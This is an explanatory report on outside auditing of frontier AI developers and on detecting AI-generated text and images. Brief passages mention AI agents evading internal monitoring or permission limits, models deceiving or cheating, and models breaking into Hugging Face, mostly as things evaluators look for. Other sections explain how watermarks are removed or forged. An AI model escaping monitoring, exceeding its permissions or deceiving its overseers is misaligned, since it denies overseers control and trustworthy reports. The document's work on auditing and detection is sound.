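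The researchers in the Volkswagen case could measure exhaust without knowing how to design an engine because they knew which gas to look for and the law set a limit on it. An evaluator of a frontier model often has neither advantage, and so may need more of the maker's skill. The FAA's position with Boeing was closer to the evaluator's, because it kept the final decision on the 737 MAX but relied on the company to tell it what the software did. An outside body with the power to block a model would need enough skilled people of its own to notice when a developer had left something out.

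## The case for splitting the work

People who want to split the work hope to use the developer's inside knowledge without letting its financial interest decide the result. The developer would supply what detection depends on, such as a watermark or access to an unreleased model, and do a first round of detection. Somebody else would then check the result, look for dangers the developer's tool can't find, or run the tool in the developer's place.

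An outsider's contribution depends on the field. A developer's image detector recognises only fakes from the developer's own generator, so an outsider can help by catching fakes from other generators. With a frontier model, the developer and the outsider examine the same model, and the outsider mainly contributes a judgement from somebody with less to lose.

### Two detectors for fake images

A detector built by an outsider can catch more fakes than one built by the developer. Suppose that 100 fake images are in circulation and one developer's generator made 40 of them. The developer's detector catches 95% of those 40 and none of the others, for a total of 38. An outsider's classifier catches 70% of all fakes, whoever made them, for a total of 70.

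Suppose a newspaper runs both tools and treats an image as suspect if either flags it. If the tools' misses are independent, the classifier catches on average 70% of the two fakes that the developer's tool missed, which brings the total for that generator to 39.4. The classifier also catches 42 of the other 60 fakes, so together the tools catch about 81 of the 100.

If s is the share of fakes that come from the developer's generator, then:

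caught by the developer's tool alone = 0.95s

caught by the outside tool alone = 0.70

caught by both together = 0.70 + 0.285s

The developer's tool alone beats the outside tool only if 0.95s is greater than 0.70, so the developer's generator must make more than about 74% of all fakes. That share is hard to reach in a market with several popular generators.

The assumption of independence matters little here. The total would be 80 if the classifier missed both of the fakes that the developer's tool missed, and 82 if it caught both. The assumption that the classifier works equally well on every generator matters more. If its makers trained it mainly on the popular generator, it might catch 38 of that generator's 40 fakes but only 32 of the other 60. It would still catch 70 overall, but the two tools together would catch only about 72, because the classifier would catch most of the same images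 as the developer's tool. An outsider therefore adds most by concentrating on generators that have no detector of their own.

The developer might also never release its tool, as OpenAI's long delay over its text detector shows. If the chance of release is 50%, someone relying only on the developer's tool will catch 19 fakes on average, and none if the tool stays private. Someone who plans to use both the developer's tool and an outside one will catch about 76 on average, and still 70 if the developer's tool is never released. If the chance of release is below about 74%, the outside tool catches more fakes on average than the developer's, even when the developer's generator makes every fake in circulation.

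Using both tools produces more false alarms. Suppose the 100 fakes are among 10,000 images, and the developer's tool wrongly flags 1% of genuine images and the classifier 5%. The developer's tool alone would flag 99 genuine images, and the two together about 589. The newspaper would catch roughly twice as many fakes as with the developer's tool alone, but would wrongly flag about six times as many genuine images. It could limit the harm from false alarms by treating a watermark match as strong evidence and a flag from the classifier as a reason for an editor to look. One outside body could run both checks if the developer licensed its detector or used a watermark that anyone can check.

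### What an audit would verify

For frontier models, the most detailed plan for splitting the work comes from Brundage and colleagues. Under their plan, an auditor would verify a company's claims about safety and security, and judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended harmful behaviour, theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

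Suppose a company claims its model can't give a novice useful help with a biological weapon. An auditor would ask whether the company's tests support that claim, whether the staff who ran the tests could have stopped the release, and whether the company uses a more capable model internally that nobody has tested as carefully. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, because a sound test of one model can give a false impression of the company's overall risk.

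They grade audits by how much confidence the conclusions deserve, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- **AAL-1** corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mostly speak only about a particular system. In the biological weapons example, they might rerun the company's tests on the model it gave them. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a minimum for frontier AI.
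- **AAL-2** requires more access to non-public information. Auditors take less of what the company tells them on trust and look at risks across the company, so they might read the raw test results and interview the people who produced them. The paper sets this as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **AAL-3** would leave fewer assumptions unchecked and cover the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. Auditors might search the company's records for tests that it never mentioned.
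- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out any deception serious enough to matter. They would need to know, for instance, that the model they examined was the one the company was really using.

Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, and the paper calls for research and trials to make such audits possible. A lower-level audit might still catch a company cheating, but a clean AAL-2 report wouldn't rule out a deception like Volkswagen's, the kind that most worries critics of self-testing.

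Auditors should get more access at higher levels. Depending on the audit, this could include the model's internal workings, its training process, records of how the company uses its computing power, minutes and other governance records, and interviews with staff. To protect trade secrets, the company could show some material on its premises to a few auditors who have signed a strict confidentiality agreement. Auditors could also use an AI system to summarise or analyse material too sensitive to hand over, though they would have to trust that system.

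The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would see the full report, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version. The findings would state the conditions under which they held and would lapse when those conditions changed. A developer can alter a model within days of an audit, so a certificate with a fixed expiry date could be out of date long before it expired.

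The paper has 48 authors, not all of whom endorse every claim in it. Some work for METR and Apollo Research, which would gain from a larger market for outside testing. Another works at Fathom, the organisation that Freedman runs. Bengio is also an author. This is consistent with his earlier call for developers to supply detectors, because building a watermark detector is a different job from judging a capability evaluation.

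### How much the developer controls

The leading developers have their own account of what outsiders are for. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the companies' industry body, describes three functions:

- **Confirmation** means checking the developer's own work. Assessors can repeat a test, review its design, or trace the argument from the results to the conclusion that a model is safe. They might ask whether a hacking exercise measures a real ability to attack computers or only skill at puzzles.
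- **Robustness** means testing the same safety claim by different methods, which the assessors choose. This includes attempts to get past the model's safeguards.
- **Supplementation** means adding people or expertise that the developer lacks, for example in a classified field. The aim is to improve the developer's assessment, with less emphasis on verifying its claims.

Reviewing a test's design and repeating the test are worth separating because each can miss errors the other would find. Someone who only reads the design won't notice a programmer's mistake in running the test, while someone who repeats the test exactly may find that mistake but reproduce a flaw in the design. Repeating a test can also require an almost identical model, the exact prompts and scoring rules, and a lot of computing power. Models vary in their answers, so a different result doesn't necessarily mean that anyone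 made an error.

The Forum's report leaves its companies with much more control than Brundage and colleagues would allow. It recommends outside assessment "where appropriate", and has developers bring in assessors at the times and depths they expect to be most informative. It also treats assessors as a complement to a company's internal processes rather than a replacement, which few people would dispute. But a company that decides when to call in an outsider, and how deeply the outsider may look, can avoid an awkward question without refusing to answer it.

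*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) proposes putting evaluators inside the company, which would reduce that control. They would usually work in the developer's offices, with access comparable to that of employees who do similar work. The proposal focuses on how companies use AI internally. An evaluator with ordinary remote access to a model can test how it responds to prompts, but can't see whether the company would notice one of its own AI agents misbehaving.

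Their proposal builds on two trials. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. They couldn't query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to review that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The trials show that companies can let outsiders in and that those outsiders can find something, but six days is hardly long enough to learn how a large company works.

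Charnock and colleagues set out choices about what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, the terms of their access, what they publish, and whom they tell about a serious problem. At a minimum, they want evaluators to cover three areas:

- how the company monitors its internal agents;
- what permissions those agents have and whether they can get round the limits;
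- whether models show signs of deception or cheating at any point during training and use.

The proposed arrangement would be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. A developer could refuse a request for information only if it gave the evaluators a specific reason. It could redact sensitive material but couldn't remove a finding just for being embarrassing. The evaluators would take serious unresolved concerns to the board and, as the practice matured, to a government body if the board did nothing.

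Working on site also has a security advantage for the developer, because evaluators can look at secret material without taking it away. But the developer takes on risks too, since evaluators will come across secrets unrelated to their task and may find something that leads to a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervision, vetting and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to host embedded evaluators, but the promises are voluntary and they could presumably withdraw them.

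### How the FRONTIER Act would divide the roles

A law could make the access compulsory. The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026 would divide the main jobs among the developer, a licensed verifier and the Commerce Department. The table describes the rules for the largest companies.

| Job | Developer | Licensed verifier | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
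| Providing access | Opens its records, systems and staff to the verifier | Reports any important limit on its access | Can ask for the full report and supporting material |
| Testing | Assesses its own models | Uses methods that it proposed when applying for a licence | Reviews those methods and can order extra assessments |
| Setting the threshold | Chooses its own risk thresholds | Judges whether the developer controls the risk adequately | Sets minimum requirements for the developer's plan |
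| Publishing | Publishes a summary and a redacted report | Sends its report to the developer and the government at the same time | Reviews disputed redactions |
| Acting on the result | Decides whether to release the model | Recommends corrections and refers imminent dangers | Can suspend a model in an emergency |

These rules would apply to a company that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending would need only a yearly audit of whether it followed its own published safety plan. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares the lighter audit to checking that a student has answered the question, and the heavier assessment to judging whether the argument is good. He also points out that a company that spent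 far more than $10 billion on research but had no revenue yet would escape both. He would apply the strictest rules to any company that met either the revenue or the spending threshold.

The bill concerns catastrophic risks, which it defines as a foreseeable chance of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of several kinds of AI behaviour, such as helping to make a weapon or evading human control. A verifier would have to decide whether the developer had reduced the risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh what remains. This is an odd thing to ask, since an expert on hacking tests has no particular skill in estimating how much a model will benefit the economy.

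The verifier would report at least every six months, and within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. The developer would have two weeks to answer a regular report, and the verifier would then have a week to say whether the proposed corrections were adequate. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to inform the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

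An unfavourable report wouldn't stop a release by itself. A developer could be fined for denying access or failing to respond, but the bill doesn't set a fine for considering the verifier's advice and rejecting it. The Commerce Department's rules could make some corrections compulsory. Otherwise, the government's main power would be an emergency order, which requires an imminent catastrophic risk. A model that was much less safe than it should be, but didn't pose such a risk, might therefore stay on the market despite the verifier's objections.

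The developer would also choose its own verifier from among those with a licence. The July bill contains no protection for whistleblowers, though an earlier draft did. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the omission. Verifiers would have a right to interview staff, but employees may keep quiet about a dangerous result, as some did at Boeing, especially if they fear losing their jobs.

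### Progress in Congress, the states and Europe

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the July bill, which went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take it up in September and add rules on containing models, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Trump's opposition to regulation made agreement difficult. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, published a summary of a revised version in November.

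By early December the revised FRONTIER Act had two rivals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, and like the FRONTIER Act it would rely on independent verifiers. A draft called the SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies, splitting the work between the developer and the state without a private verifier, but most of its measures would take 18 months to come into force. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original with Trahan, hadn't formally joined the new version. Any bill that the present Congress doesn't pass before it ends in January 2027 will lapse.

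The White House has moved in the same direction without a law. Hashim and colleagues also report that its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

Some states have gone further than Congress. Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with its AI safety law. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have displaced that law and others in California and New York. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Brundage's institute, AVERI, welcomed the bill but asked Congress to leave state laws in place until their federal replacements were ready. The revised version doesn't displace stronger state laws.

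Connecticut has chosen to pilot independent verification. California's SB 813, which failed, would have gone further by authorising approved private bodies to certify AI models. As first drafted, the bill also gave developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits over harm those models caused.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their most capable models, in addition to testing the models themselves. The code makes exceptions for a model that is similar to one already shown to be safe, and for a company that searches for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exception is realistic because there are so few qualified evaluators, but it also means that a shortage of them relaxes the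 rule for everyone. The code is closer to the Forum's approach than to a full audit, since it focuses more on testing models than on examining the companies that build them.

### When each side blames the other

Splitting a duty can make it harder to say who failed. Suppose a fake video spreads on a social media platform and no detector flags it. The developer says the platform's compression destroyed the watermark, and the platform says the watermark was too weak. With a frontier model, the developer can say the verifier approved its safeguards, and the verifier can say the developer never showed it the relevant test. Each may also take less care because it expects the other to catch mistakes. The legal defence in SB 813's first draft would have made the problem worse.

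Supporters of splitting the work can reply that the law should assign each task to one party and make the handover between them visible. In the video example, a regulator could run the detector on a watermarked file before and after uploading it to the platform. If the detector worked before the upload but failed afterwards, the platform's processing would be the likely cause. The regulator would still have to decide how much compression a watermark ought to survive.

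The July version of the FRONTIER Act takes this approach with verifiers. A verifier must record what it examined and any limits on its access, and a named senior person must certify that the report leaves out nothing important. It can hire subcontractors but remains responsible for their work. If a model it verified turns out to be inadequately controlled, the verifier loses its licence unless it can show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and that the failure came from the developer refusing to make it.

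This would make it harder to shift the blame, but it would also give the verifier a reason to recommend every correction it can think of, to protect itself. The developer would then have trouble finding the serious warnings in a long list.

The bill also makes verifiers immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence of it. A verifier that had followed the rules would be immune even from these suits. Few firms would take the work without such protection, because a small testing firm could hardly risk a billion-dollar claim. The immunity also prevents the developer from shifting damages onto its verifier. But it leaves the threat of losing a licence as the main reason for a verifier to be careful. That threat is serious for a firm that does nothing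 else, and much less so for a large audit company with plenty of other clients.

Giving one party the whole duty wouldn't solve the problem of blame. Volkswagen alone was responsible for how its cars behaved, and it could still make excuses for more than a year because it held the evidence. The bill requires the verifier to keep its own copy of the records for at least five years, which would make such excuses easier to check.

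## Does inside knowledge make a better detector?

The developer of an AI image or text generator has two advantages over an outsider who wants to detect its output. It can plant a watermark and keep the key that reveals it, and it knows its own generator better than anyone else. An outsider can't detect the watermark without the key, but familiarity with the generator seems to matter much less. People who want developers to build detectors often treat these two advantages as one.

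### How a key plants and reveals a watermark

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and before choosing each one the model gives every token it knows a probability. *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (2024) describes an early watermark that changes these probabilities slightly. In its simplest form it works like this:

1. The software combines the previous token with a secret key and runs the result through a hash function, which produces a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
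2. It uses that number to split the vocabulary in two and labels one half green.
3. It makes the green tokens a little more probable, and the model picks a token as usual.
4. It makes a new split for the next token, and so on to the end of the text.

To read the mark, the detector uses the key to repeat the first two steps at every position and counts the green tokens. People who write without the key pick green tokens about half the time. If G of a text's n tokens are green, the detector calculates:

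z = (G − n/2) / √(n/4)

The z-score is how many standard deviations the count is above the number expected by chance. Flagging every text with a z-score above 2.33 gives a false-positive rate of about 1%.

Suppose the watermark raises the share of green tokens from 50% to 60%. An unwatermarked text of 200 tokens has about 100 green ones by chance, and the detector flags a text with 117 or more. Watermarked texts average 120 but vary, so the detector catches about 69% of them. With 400 tokens, the threshold is 224, watermarked texts average 240, and the detection rate rises to about 95%. Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts because the surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to length, while random variation grows only with the square root of length.

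OpenAI's text watermark, textGrain, shows the same pattern. At a target false-positive rate of 1%, its detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. The detector did substantially worse on mathematics, where there are fewer ways to say the same thing. Changing a quarter of the words reduced the detection rate to 17%.

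Editing weakens the signal so much because each split depends on the tokens before it. If it depends on the previous four, a position keeps its signal only when those four tokens and its own are all unchanged. If an editor changes a random quarter of the tokens, about 24% of positions (0.75^5) keep their signal. In the 400-token example, the share of green tokens falls to about 52%, and the detector catches only about 8% of the texts.

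SynthID, which Google and Anthropic use for text, chooses each token through a tournament among candidates instead of using a green list. Scores that depend on the key determine which candidate wins. As Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* explains, the detector recalculates the scores and averages them. The average is about one half for human writing and higher for watermarked text.

Images, audio and video allow a similar test, although a trained neural network usually embeds and reads the mark. Meta's VideoSeal, for instance, can hide a 256-bit string. An unmarked video would match about 128 of those bits by chance, and has less than a 1% chance of matching 148 or more. A picture has far more room for a mark than a page of text, so the developer can repeat the signal in many places.

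*Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) compared how well such watermarks survive ordinary edits in text, audio, images and video. The test used five items of each type and two edited copies of each item. For text and audio, the detectors found the watermark in 9 of 10 originals but only 1 of 20 copies, after edits such as paraphrasing or changing the playback speed. For images and video, they found it in all 10 originals and 19 of 20 copies. Five items of each type is a tiny sample, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

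### What goes wrong if outsiders get the key

Without the key, a detector can't tell which tokens are green, so the developer either runs the detector itself or chooses who else may. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025) give two objections to this in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*. A patient who wants to know whether AI wrote a summary of her medical records would have to send them to the company. And if someone sues the company over a text that its model allegedly wrote, the company itself would say whether the text carries its watermark.

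Publishing the key would deal with both problems but create a worse one, because anyone could then plant the mark in any text. A forger could write a racist letter in green tokens and blame the company's model, or mark so much human writing that people stopped trusting the detector. Someone who wanted to remove a mark would also know which words to change.

Unlimited access to the detector is nearly as dangerous. Imagine a forger with a 400-token text, 240 of whose tokens are green, and a detector that reports the count. The forger changes one token, checks the count, and undoes the change unless the count has fallen. About three changes in ten succeed, so after some 60 queries the count is down to 223, just below the threshold, and only 17 tokens are different. A forger without the detector would have to change about 170 tokens at random to get the same result. (Each change also upsets the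 splits that follow it, which makes both jobs easier.)

A detector that answers only yes or no slows a forger down but doesn't stop them. The forger can damage a copy until the mark is barely detectable, then test which further changes alter the detector's answer. Young and colleagues therefore suggest giving classifiers only to trusted partners, with a limit on queries and no confidence scores. Query limits alone aren't enough, because a forger can open several accounts. Young and colleagues also want extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before anyone makes a watermark detector public.

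OpenAI and Anthropic have been similarly cautious with text. So far, they let only approved organisations use their text detectors, although both offer public tools for checking other kinds of file. This restriction makes trial and error harder for forgers, but it also means that teachers outside those organisations can't check essays, and few outsiders can measure how often the detectors are wrong. Knott and colleagues' compromise, a free public detector that limits repeated queries, is easier to defend for images because their marks survive more editing.

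A forger can sometimes deceive people without the key or repeated queries. To discredit a genuine photograph, the forger can ask an AI image editor to make a near-identical copy. A detector will correctly flag the copy, and the forger can present the result as evidence that the original is fake. Young and colleagues consider a digital signature on the original the only trustworthy protection against such claims.

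Even a genuine watermark match can mislead people about who wrote a text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that a mark doesn't show that its model, Claude, was the original author, because people also use Claude to proofread and translate. The watermark alone isn't enough to distinguish these uses from original writing, though a developer that kept logs might be able to, as Knott and colleagues suggested.

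### Watermarks that anyone can check

Fairoze and colleagues found a way to watermark text so that anyone can check the watermark but only the holder of a private key can add it. They use a digital signature, which is made with the private key and checked with a public key. The model first writes an opening passage in the usual way. The software then hashes the passage and signs the hash with the private key, which produces a signature of a few hundred bits.

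The model then hides the signature in the text that follows. In one version, it writes blocks of 16 characters, and the hash of each block gives one bit. If that bit doesn't match the next bit of the signature, the software discards the block and the model writes another. Each block takes two attempts on average. A reader can recover the bits from the finished text and use the public key to check that they form a valid signature of the opening passage.

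The scheme tolerates a few wrong bits because sometimes only one next word is likely, such as "Rex" after "Tyrannosaurus". Fairoze and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo grade the output, and it rated watermarked text about as highly as ordinary text.

The scheme practically never flags an unmarked text, and nobody without the private key can forge a new marked one. But a single signature takes up more than 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, so most emails and many school essays are too short to hold one. Generation is also slower because the model discards about half of what it writes. The detector needs a long stretch of unaltered text, so a student could usually remove the mark by rewording a sentence here and there.

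The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) concludes that reliable marks that can't be forged are easy to remove, and this trade-off seems to be general. For example, provenance metadata also relies on signatures, and a screenshot removes it. Public checking is therefore most useful to people who want to prove where something came from, such as a newspaper that signs its photographs, and much less useful for catching someone who wants to hide it.

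### Can the developer vouch for its error rate?

A watermark's false-positive rate often doesn't follow from the mathematics, according to *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), so watermarks often lack what seems to be their great advantage over classifiers. Many of the calculations average over every key that the developer might have drawn, but the developer draws one key and uses it for everything. Suppose 90% of keys never flag human writing, and the other 10% flag a tenth of it. The average false-positive rate is 1%, but a developer who drew one of the worse keys has a rate of 10%.

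The researchers tested 1,000 keys for each of several watermarks. With their own reconstruction of textGrain, the false-positive rate averaged about 1%, but some keys had much higher rates. SynthID's detector has a different problem. Its makers probably set its threshold using a sample of unmarked text, which works only if the texts people later check resemble that sample. On Python code, every SynthID key exceeded the advertised false-positive rate. In the worst cases, a detector with an advertised rate of 1% flagged more than 40% of unmarked items.

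For watermarks whose mathematics holds on average, they propose demanding stronger evidence before flagging anything. If α is the false-positive rate the developer can accept once it has a good key, and δ is the chance of drawing a bad one, then:

new threshold = α × δ

With α and δ both at 0.5%, the detector flags a text only if chance would produce a signal that strong at most once in 40,000 times. Dao and colleagues found that this reduced detection only slightly for most watermarks. But for the weak watermark in the example above, the detection rate for 400-token texts would fall from 95% to about 50%. The correction doesn't work for the version of SynthID that Google probably uses.

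These experiments didn't use the companies' own keys, so Google or OpenAI may have been lucky with theirs. The companies can find out by running their detectors on large amounts of genuine material, whereas an outsider needs their permission to run that test for text. Inside knowledge is an advantage here, but it helps the public only if the company runs the test and publishes the result.

Outsiders can also improve the statistics once a developer publishes its method. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, studied OpenAI's design from its technical report. OpenAI limits how strongly the key steers the model, so that the model's answers stay varied. They proved that this can make the mark harder to find in a heavily edited text. Take a text of 10,000 tokens in which the model is about 90% sure of each next token. Very roughly, about 10% of the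 positions must keep their mark for any detector to find textGrain, compared with 3% for an older watermark. (The theory describes how these requirements change with length, so the exact figures could differ.)

They also propose a different way to combine the scores of individual tokens. In theory, their method misses fewer watermarked texts than OpenAI's as texts get longer. Two statisticians at the University of Pennsylvania could work this out without joining OpenAI, but anyone using their test still needs OpenAI's key to calculate the scores.

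### Developers' detectors without a key

Classifiers give a better test of whether knowing the generator helps, because they don't use a planted signal. The best-known evidence that it does is a 2019 study by Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, *Defending Against Neural Fake News*. They built Grover, a language model that wrote fake news articles, and then turned several models, including Grover, into classifiers. They trained each one on 10,000 articles, half written by people and half by Grover. The classifier built from Grover was right 92% of the time, and the best of the others 73%.

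This comparison exaggerates the value of familiarity. The winning classifier was more than four times as large as that rival, and it had been trained on news articles, the same kind of text used in the test. OpenAI got the opposite result with its GPT-2 model later that year. A classifier built on RoBERTa, a Facebook model with a different design, did better than one of similar size built on GPT-2 itself, and reached about 95% accuracy in the tests during GPT-2's staged release. OpenAI trained that classifier, but anyone with enough samples of GPT-2's writing could have done so.

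Outside companies such as GPTZero and Pangram now sell classifiers for AI-written text. Dao and colleagues call such classifiers extremely successful in many domains, but don't think one without a guaranteed false-positive rate should decide whether a student has cheated.

OpenAI's text classifier, released in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT, did badly. OpenAI had trained a language model on pairs of human and AI-written texts on the same topics, aiming to recognise text from many companies' models. In OpenAI's test, the classifier caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. At those rates, if AI had written a tenth of the texts, only about 24% of the classifier's flags would have been right. It was also very unreliable on texts shorter than 1,000 characters.

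OpenAI withdrew the classifier that July because of its low accuracy, according to Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*. The company that knew ChatGPT best couldn't reliably recognise AI writing by its style. The classifier's eventual replacement, textGrain, has an easier job because it recognises only marked text from OpenAI's models.

In May 2024, OpenAI gave a group of testers a classifier for images from its DALL-E 3 generator. It caught about 98% of DALL-E 3 images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of images that AI hadn't made. But it flagged only about 5 to 10% of images from other companies' generators. OpenAI had designed it to recognise its own images, but an editor checking a suspicious picture rarely knows which generator might have made it.

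We can't tell from the 98% how much inside knowledge helped. DALL-E 3 had been on sale for months, so an outsider could have collected thousands of its images and trained a classifier on them. To measure OpenAI's advantage, someone would have had to test its classifier and the outsider's on the same images.

OpenAI has since moved to planted signals. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced in May that OpenAI would add SynthID to its images alongside the signed metadata it already used, and offer a public tool that looks for both. If the tool finds neither, it doesn't report that the image came from somewhere else.

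### How well do general detectors work today?

Young and colleagues only "speculate" that Microsoft's own classifiers reach about 95% accuracy on familiar generators, and they warn that detection is harder when AI has changed only part of a picture. They cite a precision below 70% for off-the-shelf image detectors on difficult tests. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, so it depends on the base rate and can't be compared directly with accuracy.

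Detectors perform much worse when someone tries to fool them. In one study, attacks often reduced the share of deepfakes that detectors caught to below 70%, and sometimes to below 30%. Training detectors on examples of such attacks can help. In Microsoft's experiments, it cut the success rate of attackers who couldn't see inside the detector from 41% to 2%. This kind of defence needs people who keep attacking the detector and retraining it, but it doesn't require any knowledge of how the generator works.

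Many benchmarks can make detectors look better than they are because they use fakes that researchers made in a laboratory. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) instead collected fakes that people had spread, mostly on social media. The benchmark contains 45 hours of video, more than 56 hours of audio and nearly 2,000 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. They measured how well open-source detectors ranked fakes above genuine items, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Scores were 50% lower than on earlier benchmarks for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images, a drop that would leave even an excellent detector close to guessing.

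Commercial detectors and open-source detectors retrained on some of the new material did better, but neither matched human forensic experts. The improvement after retraining suggests that much of the problem was outdated training examples, which outsiders can replace themselves. They have to keep replacing them because people keep making fakes with new generators.

Newer tools haven't obviously solved the problem. In the summer of 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia introduced a video detector that looks for statistical traces of AI generation and needs no watermark. The EBU (2026) got mixed results when it tried the demonstration version. Young and colleagues point out that as detectors improve, people trust them more, so the fakes they still miss do more damage.

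### An outsider with early access

A detection specialist can have some of the developer's inside knowledge without being the developer. Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detectors, has partnerships with ElevenLabs and Respeecher, which make synthetic voices. Regan writes in *Why Reality Defender Partners with Generative AI Companies* that partners let Reality Defender analyse their models before releasing them. It can then train its detectors to recognise a new voice generator before criminals get access to it.

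It is plausible that early access to a new generator improves detection, but Regan works for Reality Defender and gives no accuracy figures. To test the claim, the company would have to compare its detection rates on the generator with and without that access.

The benefit of inside knowledge is probably a head start. For example, a detector might catch 50% of a new generator's fake recordings before retraining and 90% afterwards. If people make 1,000 of these recordings a day, and the developer would otherwise need 30 days to collect samples and retrain, early access lets it catch 12,000 more fakes. After that, access adds little, because any customer can generate as many samples as they like. The benefit returns with each new version of the generator.

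Such partnerships also depend on the developer's goodwill, so they don't help with generators whose developers refuse or with those that criminals build themselves. But an outsider with several partners can combine what it learns from all of them in one detector, which a single developer usually can't do.

### How large is the insider's advantage?

The developer's advantage is greatest for images and video from its own generator. A good watermark survives most ordinary edits to them, and no outsider can read a secret watermark without the developer's help. The watermark key is also very useful for long, unedited text, though outside classifiers may now come close. In all these cases, the developer benefits mainly from having planted a signal. Grover is the best evidence that familiarity with the generator helps even without a planted signal, but the GPT-2 result is evidence against this.

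The advantage shrinks or disappears when:

- the text is short, heavily edited or translated, or leaves little choice of words, as mathematics does;
- the item comes from another company's generator, or from one that didn't yet plant a mark;
- someone has used an open-weight model and switched its watermark off.

A determined forger can choose any of these, so the key is best at catching people who aren't trying very hard to hide.

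A fair test would separate the sources of the advantage by comparing four detectors:

- the developer's watermark detector, with the key that the company really uses;
- a classifier that the developer trains with full access to its generator;
- a classifier that an outsider trains on samples from before the release;
- a classifier that the same outsider trains only on samples that any customer could get.

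Comparing the developer's two detectors would show how much the key helps. Comparing the developer's classifier with the outsider's would show how much full access helps, if both had similar budgets and similarly sized models. Comparing the outsider's two classifiers would measure the head start that Reality Defender says it gets. None of the studies above makes all these comparisons.

Someone other than the two competitors should choose the test items and keep them secret. The items should include work from other generators and copies edited in ways people really edit them. Both detectors should be set to the same false-positive rate, since otherwise one could win just by flagging more of everything. Attackers should get the same number of queries against each detector.

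The test also needs plenty of genuine material. To be 95% confident that a detector's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, a tester has to run it on about 3,000 genuine items with no false alarms. Dao and colleagues' results for Python code suggest testing each type of content separately, because a detector that is safe for news articles may not be safe for programming assignments.

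## Do developers release detectors and keep them working?

A developer can build a good detector and then keep it private, as OpenAI did with its first text watermark. Willison (2024), in *4th August 2024*, an entry on his technology blog, quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of two surveys from April 2023. In one, people around the world supported a tool for detecting AI text by four to one. In the other, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and rivals didn't, and 69% expected a detection tool to lead to false accusations.

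Most people wanted the detector, but it would have flagged the writing of OpenAI's own customers. The 30% is probably an overestimate, because people can easily say in a survey that they would use a product less without doing so. But losing even a few users would have cost OpenAI money, and the detector would have earned little. Willison adds that anyone determined to cheat could have switched to a rival's unmarked model, so OpenAI might have lost users without preventing much cheating.

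### The reasons OpenAI gave

OpenAI's *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), which the company updated on the same day as Willison's post, gives other reasons and doesn't mention customers. OpenAI had put images and audio first because it thought them riskier. It called its text watermark highly accurate, even after paraphrasing, but said that people could easily get around it by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character between all the words and then deleting the characters.

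OpenAI also worried that a detector could stigmatise people who use AI legitimately, such as non-native speakers who want help with their English. Even a low false-positive rate produces many false accusations when people check a lot of text.

These are good reasons not to give the detector to every teacher, but weaker reasons to keep it from everyone. OpenAI could have let researchers test it, as it was already doing with its classifier for DALL-E 3 images. Researchers could have measured, for instance, how often it flagged people who had used ChatGPT only to correct their grammar.

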